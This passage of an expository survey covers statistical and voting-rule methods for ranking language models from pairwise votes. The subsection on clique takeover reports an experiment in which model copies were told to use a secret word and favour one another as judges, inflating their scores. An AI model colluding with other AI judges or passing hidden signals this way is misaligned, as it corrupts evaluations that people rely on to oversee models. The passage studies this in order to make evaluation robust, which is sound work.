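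### Whether the misfit matters on a leaderboard

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested statistical models that allow cycles on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that they predicted held-out votes almost no better than Bradley-Terry. Tang and colleagues found similar results for Elo2k.

They did find, however, that votes between related models are more lopsided than the Bradley-Terry scores imply. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. To match the votes, the predicted log-odds had to be multiplied by an estimated 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A factor of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. Thurstone's general model predicts this pattern if the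 qualities of near-copies are correlated.

Stretching a gap never changes which model is ahead, so this effect can't create a cycle, but it can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose model A is 100 Elo points above an older version of itself, B, and an unrelated model, C, is 20 points below B. With the gap between A and B stretched, A beats B 69% of the time but beats the weaker C only 67%.

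Correcting for the effect roughly halved the error in the predicted odds between related models but barely changed the leaderboard order. The factors were smaller, at 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06, when the researchers counted ties as half-wins, as Arena does. In a later dataset of 135,634 votes on 53 newer models, the factors were in the same direction but had wide margins of error.

Cycles are a minor problem in a large arena, where ordinary sampling error is more likely to put models with similar scores in the wrong order. A company deciding whether its new model beats the old one has more reason to distrust the published scores, and the direct votes between the two models are a better guide. Cycles matter most where there is little averaging, such as when an AI judge ranks a few answers to one prompt or a benchmark uses a single baseline to separate models of similar quality.

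## Spectral ranking, and how the methods compare on the same data

Bradley-Terry and HodgeRank both find the scores that best fit the votes. Spectral methods instead turn the votes into a random walk between the models and score each model by how often the walk visits it. Google's PageRank algorithm scores web pages in a similar way, by following links at random. The methods are called "spectral" because they use eigenvectors to calculate the long-run share of visits without simulating the walk.

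### Rank Centrality

Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, proposed the version that statisticians have studied most. The walk starts at any model. At each step it moves from the current model i to an opponent j with probability

P(i → j) = *p*(j beats i) / d,

where *p*(j beats i) is j's observed win rate against i, and d is the largest number of opponents that any model has. Otherwise it stays where it is. The walk therefore drifts towards models that win, and it leaves a strong model less often than a weak one.

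In the three-model example, every model has two opponents, so d is 2. C beats A 60% of the time, so the walk moves from A to C with probability 0.60/2 = 0.30.

| From | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| **B** | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| **C** | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

If the walk is equally likely to start at each model, the probabilities of being at A, B and C after one step are 0.367, 0.333 and 0.300, in proportion to their 110, 100 and 90 wins. After more steps, the probabilities also depend on which models each one beat. They settle at 0.382, 0.322 and 0.296, which are the Rank Centrality scores. These scores form the left eigenvector of the table with eigenvalue 1, so another step leaves them unchanged.

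The order is A, B, C, as with Bradley-Terry, but on the Elo scale the walk's scores put A 30 points above B and B 14 points above C, whereas both gaps are 23 points under Bradley-Terry. When all pairs have equal numbers of votes, Bradley-Terry scores depend only on each model's total wins. In the walk, a win is worth more if the beaten model has a high score, because the walk spends more time at that model and so has more chances to move from it to the winner. C ends up closer to B because most of C's wins are against A, the leader, while most of B's are against C, which is last.

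With a slightly larger difference of this kind, the two methods rank B and C differently. If A had beaten B by 78 to 22, B would have 92 wins and C 90, so Bradley-Terry would still put B second. The walk would put C ahead of B, with shares of 0.303 and 0.281.

### Why the walk recovers Bradley-Terry strengths

Suppose that the Bradley-Terry model is true and there are enough votes to measure every win rate exactly. As in the earlier section, let γ = e^θ, so that j beats i with probability γ(j)/(γ(i) + γ(j)). If the walk spends time at each model in proportion to its γ, the rate of moves from i to j is proportional to

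γ(i) × γ(j)/(γ(i) + γ(j)).

Swapping i and j leaves this expression unchanged, so there are as many moves from i to j as from j to i, a condition called *detailed balance*. Since the moves cancel for each pair, the share of time spent at each model stays the same. If the comparison graph is connected, no other set of shares has this property, so the walk recovers the strengths.

With cyclic votes, the moves into and out of each item balance in total, but not between each pair. In 1,000 steps of the example, the walk goes from A to C about 115 times and from C to A about 59 times. Extra moves from C to B and from B to A make up the difference.

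The divisor d must be the same for every model. One of the older methods that Negahban and colleagues tested divides instead by each model's own number of opponents. This makes the shares proportional to γ times that number, so a model scores higher just for having met more opponents. In their simulations, the error of this method did not vanish however many times they repeated each comparison. The error of ranking by overall win rate did not vanish either, because some items had faced harder opponents.

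Rank Centrality can place teams with the same win rate far apart because their opponents differed in strength. In the 2012 one-day international cricket results that Negahban and colleagues analysed, England and Scotland had both won 60% of their matches, but the method ranked England third and Scotland twelfth out of 16 teams.

The basic method uses only the win rate in each pairing and ignores the number of votes. Tripling the votes between C and A at the same 60–40 split therefore leaves the scores unchanged, but reverses the order under Bradley-Terry unless the analyst reweights the votes. But a win rate from two votes counts as much as one from 2,000. In data from the 2002 NASCAR season, the method ranked P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett first and second, although each had driven only one race and finished fourth. Negahban and colleagues recommend adding the same small number to both sides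 of every result, which pulls each win rate towards 50%. With one such correction, Jones and Pruett dropped to 11th and 12th.

The correction also helps with unbeaten models. Without it, the walk can never leave a model that has won all its votes, so that model gets a share of 1 and all the others get zero. Bradley-Terry has a similar problem, since it gives an unbeaten model infinite strength.

### How accurate the scores are

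Negahban and colleagues prove a bound on the error when an evaluator picks the pairs at random. Suppose that each model meets about d others and that each pair has k votes. The relative error in the scores of *n* models is then, with high probability, at most a constant times

√(ln *n* / (k d)).

The product k d is the number of votes per model, so halving the bound takes four times as many votes. The constant grows with the ratio between the largest and smallest γ. No method can reduce the worst-case error faster than 1/√(k d), so Rank Centrality is close to the best possible. In simulations with 400 items, its error was almost the same as that of the likelihood fit.

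For other comparison graphs, the bound also depends on the *spectral gap*, which measures how well connected the graph is. It is defined using a second walk, which moves to a random opponent at each step regardless of the results. The spectral gap is 1 minus the second-largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of this walk's transition matrix. It is close to 1 if the walk's position soon stops depending on where it started, and close to 0 if the walk stays in one part of the graph for a long time.

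The gap is 0.95 for 20 models that have all met one another, and 0.02 for two groups of 10 with only one pair linking them. The error bound is inversely proportional to the gap, so with the same number of votes per model it is more than 50 times as large in the second case. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but any comparison between the two groups still depends on the votes for a single pair.

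A small average error can still hide a large error for one of the leading models. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, therefore bounded the largest error in any score. They show that Rank Centrality and a Bradley-Terry fit with a penalty on large strengths both identify the top K models exactly, with high probability, once the number of votes reaches the order of

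*n* ln *n* / Δ², where Δ = (γ(K) − γ(K+1)) / γ(max).

Here γ(K) and γ(K+1) belong to the last model inside the top K and the first one outside it. No method can reduce the number of votes needed by more than a constant factor. Identifying the single best model takes about 70 times as many votes when its lead is 7 Elo points as when its lead is 70.

The constant factor can still matter. According to *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking* (2020), when an analyst accepts a few mistakes in the top k, the likelihood fit achieves the best possible error rate but the spectral method does not. All these results also assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true and that pairs are chosen at random, and large arenas meet neither condition.

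### From a random walk to the likelihood fit

The Bradley-Terry fit is itself the long-run state of a random walk. Let w(i,j) be the number of votes that i won against j. Rearranging the condition that expected wins equal actual wins gives, for every model i,

Σ γ(j) w(i,j)/(γ(i) + γ(j)) = γ(i) Σ w(j,i)/(γ(i) + γ(j)),

where both sums run over i's opponents j. The left side is the flow into model i and the right side is the flow out of it, for a walk that moves from i to j at a rate of w(j,i)/(γ(i) + γ(j)). *Spectral Survival Analysis* (2025) credits the method based on this relationship to Maystre and Grossglauser, who derived it for choices among any number of items.

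The walk's rates depend on the strengths, so the method has to find the strengths in rounds. The procedure described in *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2023) starts with equal strengths, finds the walk's long-run shares, uses them as the new strengths and repeats until the numbers stop changing. When all pairs have equal numbers of votes, the first round is the same as Rank Centrality. In the example, the gaps are 30 and 14 points after the first round and 24.5 and 23.5 after the second, and further rounds bring both to 23, the Bradley-Terry value.

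The single-round version is *Luce Spectral Ranking*. *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* (2023) also describes an accelerated algorithm from 2018, whose random walk converges faster. An analyst can choose between one quick round and the full likelihood fit. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and there are plenty of votes, both give nearly the same scores. If the model doesn't hold, more rounds bring the scores closer to the Bradley-Terry fit, but not necessarily closer to voters' preferences.

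### EigenBench: when the models are also the judges

Rank Centrality gives more weight to wins against strong opponents, but it counts every voter equally. When AI models judge one another, an eigenvector can also give more weight to judges that score well themselves. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to measure how closely language models follow a set of values, such as kindness or conservatism, for which there is no answer key.

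EigenBench starts with a written list of criteria, called a constitution, and a set of questions, mostly from the Reddit forum AskReddit. Two models answer a question without knowing the criteria. A third model, the judge, sees the criteria and both answers but isn't told which models wrote them. It comments on each answer, then picks the better one or declares a tie. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as ties.

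The researchers then fit a version of Davidson's tie model in which the strength of model j depends on judge i. Each judge has a list of numbers for the qualities it pays attention to, and each model has a list for how much of each quality it shows. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up gives the strength. From the fitted strengths they calculate T(i,j), the probability that judge i would pick j's answer as the best if it compared the answers of all the models. The final scores t satisfy

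t(j) = Σ t(i) T(i,j),

where the sum runs over all the judges i. One can picture a rotating office in which each judge appoints as its successor the model with the best answer. A model's score is the share of time that it spends in office.

The method assumes that a model that shows a quality is also a better judge of it. Chang and colleagues consider this likely for kindness but less so for plain speaking. They test the method on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that have correct answers. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without seeing the answer key, and the resulting ranking put only 12 of the 105 pairs of models in the wrong order. This is good evidence that the models' pooled judgments are informative, but weaker evidence for the weights, because the highest score was only 1.6 times the lowest and a simple average of the judgments would have given a similar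 result.

They also asked seven people, some of whom wrote the paper, to judge answers for kindness. The reported average distance between two people's scores was 0.313, the same as between a person and a model, but the first figure includes each person's zero distance from themselves. Without those zeros it is 0.37, so people differed more from one another than from the models. Part of that is probably noise, since each person judged only about 50 questions.

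### How a clique can take over

The weights can reward models that favour one another. Suppose five models act as judges, and two of them form a clique. The three honest judges divide their trust equally among the five models, so each gives the clique 40% in total, while each clique member gives it 90%. A simple average over the five judges would give the clique 60% of the total score. With eigenvector weights, the clique's higher score increases its influence as a judge, which raises its score again, until it holds 80%. If its members gave all their trust to each other, the clique would get the entire score despite being a minority.

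Chang and colleagues tried such an attack by instructing copies of one model to use a secret word, "plebeian", in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. They added between one and five of these copies to three honest versions of the same model. The colluding copies' scores rose rapidly as their number grew, even though they did not always favour one another as instructed.

The researchers report that the honest models' scores hardly changed, but they had fixed the average of those three scores in advance, so the result shows only that the attack hardly changed the honest models' scores relative to one another. They expect that a more forceful prompt would let the colluders dominate once they were a majority. By the calculation above, a minority could also dominate if it was loyal enough.

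Models from one developer might favour one another even without a secret word, if they share a style that each considers good. Human judges with a fixed weight would limit the feedback, and EigenBench has an option for including them. If the human judges held 20% of the weight in the five-model example and gave the clique 40% of their trust, the clique's score would fall from 80% to 67%.

### Tests on arena votes

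*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared Elo, Glicko, Bradley-Terry and a Markov chain on two sets of human votes. The University of Michigan's guidance on leaderboards described this comparison. The Chatbot Arena data had 244,978 votes on 57 models, with between 954 and 30,416 votes per model. The SLAM data had 2,858 votes spread almost evenly across 11 models.

One measure was how often a ranking kept the order of three models when most voters preferred the first to the second and the second to the third. Another was an F1 score, which compares predicted and actual win counts on held-out votes and is 1 when they match perfectly.

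| Method | Triples kept in order, Arena | Triples kept in order, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 68% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Bradley-Terry | 77% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

On the evenly spread SLAM votes, the methods predicted equally well, and the correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. On the Arena votes, the correlation was still 0.94 between the Elo and Bradley-Terry rankings, but only 0.74 between the Elo and Markov chain rankings.

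We can infer little about Rank Centrality from the Markov chain's poor result, because the two methods use different rules for their random walks. The Markov chain picks one of the current model's matches at random, then moves to the winner with probability 0.8 or to the loser with probability 0.2. Under this rule, equally good models receive scores in proportion to how many matches they have played. This does no harm on SLAM, but on Arena some models had 32 times as many matches as others.

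Bradley-Terry's low F1 score on the Arena votes is harder to explain. Daynauth and colleagues attribute it to the method overestimating models that win most of their matches, such as GPT-4 Turbo. But a Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each model's total wins on the data used for fitting, so it should not overestimate those totals by much on similar votes. Ties may be the cause, because a fit that drops them will predict too many wins if the analyst applies it to all matches.

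The researchers recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley-Terry for most others, and advise against Elo. The case against Elo is the most convincing, because its rankings remained unstable even when averaged over 1,000 orders of the votes. Glicko's advantage over Bradley-Terry depends on the F1 score, but Glicko kept far fewer triples in order.

### Tests on mathematics and on training rewards

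The choice of method matters less when every model takes the same test. Hariri and colleagues compared the 72 ranking methods on four benchmarks of 30 competition problems each. Depending on the benchmark, 19 to 34 of the methods gave exactly the same order as average accuracy. The mean rank correlation with the accuracy order was 0.93 to 0.95, where 1 means identical orders. The least similar rankings, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.79, came mainly from a few voting rules and from methods that give harder problems more weight.

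With one attempt per problem instead of 80, even the best method's correlation with the full accuracy order fell to between 0.78 and 0.86. Collecting more attempts therefore made more difference than choosing among the better methods. Repeatability was also a poor guide to agreement with accuracy. When the researchers pooled the four benchmarks, a voting rule called Nanson's method gave the most repeatable rankings from single attempts but agreed with the accuracy order less well than a simple average did.

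More data does not always make the methods agree, because they measure different things. Average accuracy counts every problem a model solves, while Bradley-Terry, as Hariri and colleagues analyse it, uses only the problems that one model solves and the other fails. If one model solves two more problems than another, it may have won 3 to 1 or 30 to 28 on those problems, and Bradley-Terry treats the first as a much larger lead. Hariri and colleagues construct an example in which this makes the two methods rank models differently, however many attempts each model makes.

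A third test used the scores to train a model. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge compare a small group of answers for each prompt, and rewarded the model according to each answer's score within its group. The table shows the trained models' results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, averaged over five training runs.

| Source of the reward | Arena-Hard score |
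|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 |
| Rank Centrality | 49.9 |
| Likelihood fit (Plackett-Luce) | 51.5 |
| Win rate | 51.6 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 |
| Removing verdicts that cause cycles | 52.9 |

The last method is the researchers' own, and its lead over HodgeRank is smaller than the variation between runs. Rank Centrality trails by more than that variation can explain. A likely reason is that the judge gave only one verdict per pair, so every win rate was 0, 1 or, for a tie, 0.5. Whenever one answer beat all the others, an uncorrected random walk would have stayed on that answer once it got there. That answer would then get the entire reward, and the training could not distinguish the second-best answer from the worst. HodgeRank and win rates still give those two answers different scores.

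### When the order changes

A few changes to the three-model example show which features of the data make the methods disagree. In this table, Bradley-Terry and HodgeRank weight every vote equally.

| Votes | Bradley-Terry | HodgeRank | Rank Centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 300 votes between C and A, still split 60–40 | C, B, A | C, B, A | A, B, C |
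| A beats B by 78 to 22 | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, C, B |
| No votes between C and A | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |

In the second row, the results differ because the methods give different weight to a pairing with extra votes. Reweighting the votes so that all pairs count equally, as Arena does, removes this difference. In the third row, all pairs already count equally and the results differ because of the cycle, so more votes with the same splits would not bring them together. *Can LLMs Rank?* makes the general point that the more circular triples there are, the more a ranking depends on how the method resolves them. If the votes fitted the Bradley-Terry model, all three methods would give the same order with enough votes, but with few votes they could still order models of similar strength differently.

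But agreement between methods doesn't prove that a ranking is right. In the last row, all three methods put A first and C last because nobody has compared A and C directly. In the original example, 60% of voters preferred C to A.

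## Leaderboards as voting rules

A leaderboard resembles an election in which models are the candidates and users are the voters. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, have worked on cyclic majorities since the eighteenth century. They have proposed several rules for choosing a winner when majorities form a cycle, and have proved results about which good properties a single rule can have at once.

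*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* treats each task in a benchmark as a voter that ranks the competitors by their scores on it. Only the order within each task counts, so nobody has to convert seconds, points and percentages into a common unit. By contrast, a vote on an arena shows only how one user ranks two competitors.

### Arrow's theorem

Suppose every voter ranks three or more candidates, and a rule must turn any possible set of these rankings into one overall ranking. Two conditions seem reasonable. If every voter prefers A to B, the overall ranking should put A above B. The overall order of A and B should also depend only on how voters rank those two, not on where they put C, a condition called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the only rule that meets both conditions is a dictatorship, which always copies one particular voter's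 ranking.

Deciding each pair by majority vote meets both conditions without a dictator, but it produces a ranking only when the majorities form a consistent order. With the three groups of judges in the first section, they form a cycle instead. Any non-dictatorial method that always ranks A, B and C must violate one of the conditions for some set of voters, and in practice the violated condition is nearly always independence.

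### The Borda count inside Bradley-Terry

The Borda count gives a candidate one point for every candidate that a voter ranks below it. With the same three groups of judges, A gets two points from the 40% who put it first and one from the 30% who put it second, an average of 1.1. B averages 1.0 and C 0.9. These averages match the models' 110, 100 and 90 wins. Dividing each average by the number of opponents gives the model's average win rate.

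*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry fit to votes from people with different preferences ranks the candidates by Borda count. An earlier section showed that the fit ranks candidates by total wins when all pairs have equal numbers of votes. The theorem implies that the fit combines votes by the same rule whether voters disagree because they have different tastes, apply different criteria or make mistakes.

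That rule does not always favour what benefits people most on average. In an example from the same paper, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users have high incomes. They would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so most votes go against answers that mention them. But the information is only a small nuisance to the majority and is very valuable to the low-income minority. Votes do not record how much each person cares, and the researchers prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone. Bradley-Terry recovers it if the variation between voters is random and has the same distribution for every answer.

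The researchers also trained models to score chatbot answers, using comparisons that people had judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, the model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers. Pooling the comparisons set a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness that nobody had chosen.

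The theorem assumes unlimited votes and an equal chance of selection for every pair, and it fails when sampling is uneven. Tripling the votes between C and A reverses the ranking from an unweighted fit, but the Borda count still ranks the models A, B, C because it averages win rates. Arena's reweighting makes the two rankings agree again, except when some pairs have never been compared.

### Condorcet methods

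The Marquis de Condorcet argued in 1785 that a candidate who beats every other head to head should win. The Borda count can choose a different winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five people choosing a colour. Two rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each rival by three votes to two, but red has 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2. Removing green, which nobody ranks first, would make blue the Borda winner, so the Borda count violates independence.

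A defender of the Borda count could reply that red is the better compromise, since two people put blue last and nobody puts red last.

*Condorcet methods* always choose the Condorcet winner if there is one, and differ in what they do when there isn't. Copeland's method counts the pairings that each candidate wins, so A, B and C tie with one each. The Kemeny-Young method chooses the order that contradicts the fewest votes. The order A, B, C contradicts 120 of the 300 votes, and the next best orders contradict 140. Ranked pairs accepts the results one at a time, starting with the widest margin, and skips any that would complete a cycle. Here it skips C's win over A, so it also gives A, B, C. Schulze's method, which compares the strongest chains of wins between candidates, gives the same order.

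Kemeny-Young soon becomes infeasible, because 16 candidates already have 21 trillion possible orders. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) approximates it by giving each candidate a rating r and each vote a penalty of

1 / (1 + e^((r(winner) − r(loser))/τ)).

The penalty is close to 0 if the winner's rating is much higher than the loser's, and close to 1 if it is much lower. When τ is small, the sum of the penalties is roughly the number of votes that the ratings contradict. Bradley-Terry's penalty for an upset keeps growing with the gap between the ratings, whereas this one never exceeds 1. The method gives a Condorcet winner the highest rating, which Elo does not guarantee. Across 865 sets of rankings from a public archive, its order differed from the exact Kemeny-Young order on an average of at most about 4% of pairs.

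Less is known about how it would perform on arena votes. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to combine rankings of game-playing algorithms, with each game as a voter. The original paper tested it on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, played by 52,958 people. It came closer than the other methods to the best possible ranking on held-out games. On the same dataset, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* found that Copeland's method predicted finishing orders better than Elo did, and the Borda count worse. But the data were far sparser than a typical arena's, since at most one pair of players in 2,000 had ever met.

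### Adding a copy of C

A *clone* is a copy or near-copy of a candidate. Suppose C's developer enters the same model again as C′, which ties with C and has the same record as C against A and B.

| | against A | against B | against C | against C′ | Total wins (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 70 | 40 | 40 | 150 |
| **B** | 30 | – | 70 | 70 | 170 |
| **C** | 60 | 30 | – | 50 | 140 |
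| **C′** | 60 | 30 | 50 | – | 140 |

Under Bradley-Terry, counting C twice moves B from 23 Elo points behind A to 35 ahead, although no vote between A and B has changed. B gains because it usually beats C, while A usually loses to C. HodgeRank and Rank Centrality also move B into first place. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method still rank the models A, B, C, with the two copies of C tied. Under Kemeny-Young, the rankings A > B > C > C′ and B > C > C′ > A now tie for best, and another copy of C would put B first.

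Clones can distort scores even without a cycle. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these three results gives A a 78% chance of beating C. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to about 63%, because the many close contests with B outweigh the single lopsided one between A and C.

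Developers often have several similar versions of a model on a leaderboard at once, and these clones can unintentionally distort the ranking. Developers may also enter clones on purpose, and Hays and colleagues prove that this can benefit the developer even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct.

### Maximal lotteries

Another response to a cycle is to choose a model at random instead of declaring a single winner. The probabilities come from a game in which two players each secretly name a model. The payoff is the margin between the two models, so a player who names A against B gains 0.40. A player who always names the same model can be beaten, because every model in the cycle loses to another. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities for naming each model that no opponent can beat on average. It is a Nash equilibrium strategy of the game.

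In the three-model example, the probabilities must break even against every model:

- against A: −0.4 *p*(B) + 0.2 *p*(C) = 0
- against B: 0.4 *p*(A) − 0.4 *p*(C) = 0
- against C: −0.2 *p*(A) + 0.4 *p*(B) = 0

So the lottery picks A with probability 0.4, B with 0.2 and C with 0.4. Each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C is last by Borda count but has the same probability as A, because C beats A and the lottery picks B, which beats C, least often. If C′, a copy of C, joins, the two copies share C's 0.4, and A and B keep their probabilities.

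A third useful property, besides choosing Condorcet winners and resisting clones, is *population consistency*. If a population-consistent rule picks the same winner for two separate groups of voters, it also picks that winner when the groups vote together. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* compares voting rules on all three properties.

| Rule | Chooses a Condorcet winner | Resists clones | Population consistent | Result for A, B and C |
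|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | no | no | yes | A, B, C |
| Copeland | yes | no | no | three-way tie |
| Kemeny-Young | yes | no | no | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | yes | yes | no | A, B, C |
| Maximal lotteries | yes | yes | yes | 40%, 20%, 40% |

No deterministic rule can both choose Condorcet winners and be population consistent. Maximal lotteries do both by assigning each model a probability, and they are quick to compute even for many models. To turn a lottery into a ranking, the same paper proposes putting the models with positive probability in the top tier, removing them and repeating the process with the rest. A, B and C would all be in the same tier.

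### From equilibria to ratings

In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging*, an equilibrium rating that uses log-odds as the payoff. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads the probability most evenly. A model's rating is its average log-odds against a model drawn from that equilibrium. A, B and C all get a rating of zero, with or without C′.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium puts all its probability on that model, so every other model's rating depends only on its comparisons with the winner, as if the winner were a fixed baseline. With 100 such comparisons, a model's rating would have a standard error of about 35 Elo points, however many times it had been compared with other models.

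Nash averaging predates chatbot arenas. Balduzzi and colleagues tested it on 20 players of 54 Atari video games. The version they used is a game in which one side picks players and the other picks the tasks hardest for them. Humans tied for first place with the best AI systems, which suggested that the usual averages included too many games that suited the AI.

The equilibrium can also give most of the data no weight. When *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* applied Nash averaging to eight Atari systems, only 4 of the 54 games had any weight. When human and random players were added, four games again had weight, but only one was from the original four. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, GPT-4 came first on every task but one. Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on that task and rated GPT-4 equal to GPT-3.5 Turbo. A voting rule that treats each task as one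 voter would rank GPT-4 first.

*Deviation Ratings* (2025) generalises Nash averaging with another kind of equilibrium, in a way that gives unique ratings and still resists clones.

### Prompts as players

The mix of prompts affects a ranking as much as the mix of models does. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a game in which one player picks a prompt and two others, the "king" and the "rebel", each pick a model. The king and the rebel each gain when a judge prefers their own model's answer, and the prompt player gains when the two answers differ clearly in quality. A penalty discourages the rebel from picking the king's model. A model's rating is how much the king's payoff would change at equilibrium if the king switched to that model.

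The researchers tested the equilibrium ranking on 17 models and 500 difficult prompts from Arena-Hard, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. The result was close to the Elo ranking. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 copies, that model fell sharply in the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500. The researchers acknowledge that Gemini may rank first partly because it preferred its own answers, but this doesn't affect the comparison before and after the copies were added.

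It is less clear that a leaderboard should ignore repeated prompts. If a thousand people ask for help with emails and one asks for a sonnet, the repetition shows what people use chatbots for. The concern raised in the paper is that developers will focus on the most common prompts. In its simulation, developers who aimed for the highest Elo rating mainly improved skills that were already common in the prompts, whereas equilibrium ratings encouraged a wider range of skills.

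The method also needs an answer from every model to every prompt, but an arena usually collects only two answers per prompt. The ratings depend largely on a small set of prompts that separate the strongest models, so they measure performance on ordinary requests less well.

In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) instead estimate a separate lottery for each prompt. Their method, NashEval, predicts the margins between models on each prompt, correcting for missing comparisons, and learns which lottery those margins imply. They tested it with ten language models and 8,742 prompts from RouterBench, using AI evaluations rather than arena votes. The table shows the average margin by which the best possible opponent would beat each method's choice, so lower is better.

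| Method | Margin lost to the best opponent |
|---|---|
| One maximal lottery for all prompts | 0.423 |
| Borda count for each prompt | 0.395 |
| NashEval | 0.380 |

Adapting to the prompt accounted for about two thirds of the improvement, and allowing for cycles accounted for the rest. In a direct contest, NashEval beat the prompt-specific Borda count by only 0.01 (50.5% to 49.5%). A simpler Bradley-Terry version leads NashEval by 0.014 in the paper's table, although the paper says that NashEval beat every competitor. NashEval would lose to the best opponent by about 69% to 31%, so predicting preferences on single prompts remains hard.

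### Small changes and divided users

A maximal lottery can change abruptly when a majority flips. Suppose that A still beats B and B still beats C by 70 votes to 30, but C beats A by only 51 to 49. The lottery then gives A and C 49% each and B 2%. If two voters switch from C to A, A becomes the Condorcet winner and its probability rises to 100%. The Borda totals barely move, from 119 to 121 wins for A and from 81 to 79 for C. Balduzzi and colleagues point out the same jump in Nash averaging. Smoothing the equilibrium makes it more stable, but clones can then affect it again.

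In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested maximal lotteries on public arena votes. The lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the result recommends one model but does not rank the others. Its win rate was also about six percentage points lower on held-out votes than on the votes used to choose it.

Averages across all users can hide large differences between groups. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, did much better against Claude Opus 4 Thinking when users wrote in languages other than English. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a *robust lottery*, which maximises the win rate under the least favourable mix of language groups. This lottery spread the probability over four models and cut the gap between fitted and held-out win rates to about two points, but its win rate was slightly lower in the groups that the original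 lottery served best.

Populations with different preferences can produce identical pairwise results. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes a population in which 60% of users rank six models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in exactly the opposite order. It then constructs a second population with the same 60–40 result in every pairing, but in which every user's favourite is a, b or c. A leaderboard with those three at the top serves the second population well, but in the first population they are the three models that 40% of users like least. Bradley-Terry, the Borda count and maximal lotteries give the same output for both populations.

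Haghtalab and colleagues propose a ranking in which, for every length *k*, no more than about 1/*k* of users prefer any one model outside the top *k* to every model inside it. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, which exceeds the limit of about a third. The researchers simulated users based on arena votes for 20 models, assuming that preferences cluster by type of prompt. The Bradley-Terry top five failed this test in two of the settings, while the proposed rankings passed at every length. But the method requires each user to answer a series of comparisons chosen based on earlier answers, which a visitor who votes only once can't do.

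### The case for averages

The strongest practical argument for Borda-like scores is that they use votes efficiently. If a model has 100 votes against each of 50 opponents, its win rate against one opponent has a standard error of 5 percentage points, but its average over all 5,000 votes has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Condorcet methods depend on who wins each pairing, and many pairings near the top of a leaderboard are too close to call with 100 votes. Bradley-Terry can also estimate results for pairs that have never met, whereas Khalaf and colleagues' calculation treats such pairs as tied.

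An average is also easier to explain. Most readers can understand "this model wins 58% of its votes against the field", but not a 20% share in an equilibrium. The alternatives seldom change the conclusion when one model beats all the others. In the Atari comparison of eight systems, all nine voting rules chose the same winner, and only one system changed its position relative to the rest. Likewise, any Condorcet method would rank the same model first in every arena dataset described earlier as having a Condorcet winner.

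An average depends on which models are in the field, so an evaluator should choose the field deliberately. In the clone example, counting C and C′ each as half an opponent gives A 110 wins and B 100, which restores the original order. The same approach could limit each model family to a fixed share of the weight. Someone would still have to decide which models are similar enough to count as one, and developers would have reason to dispute the decision.

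## Errors and biases of human and AI judges

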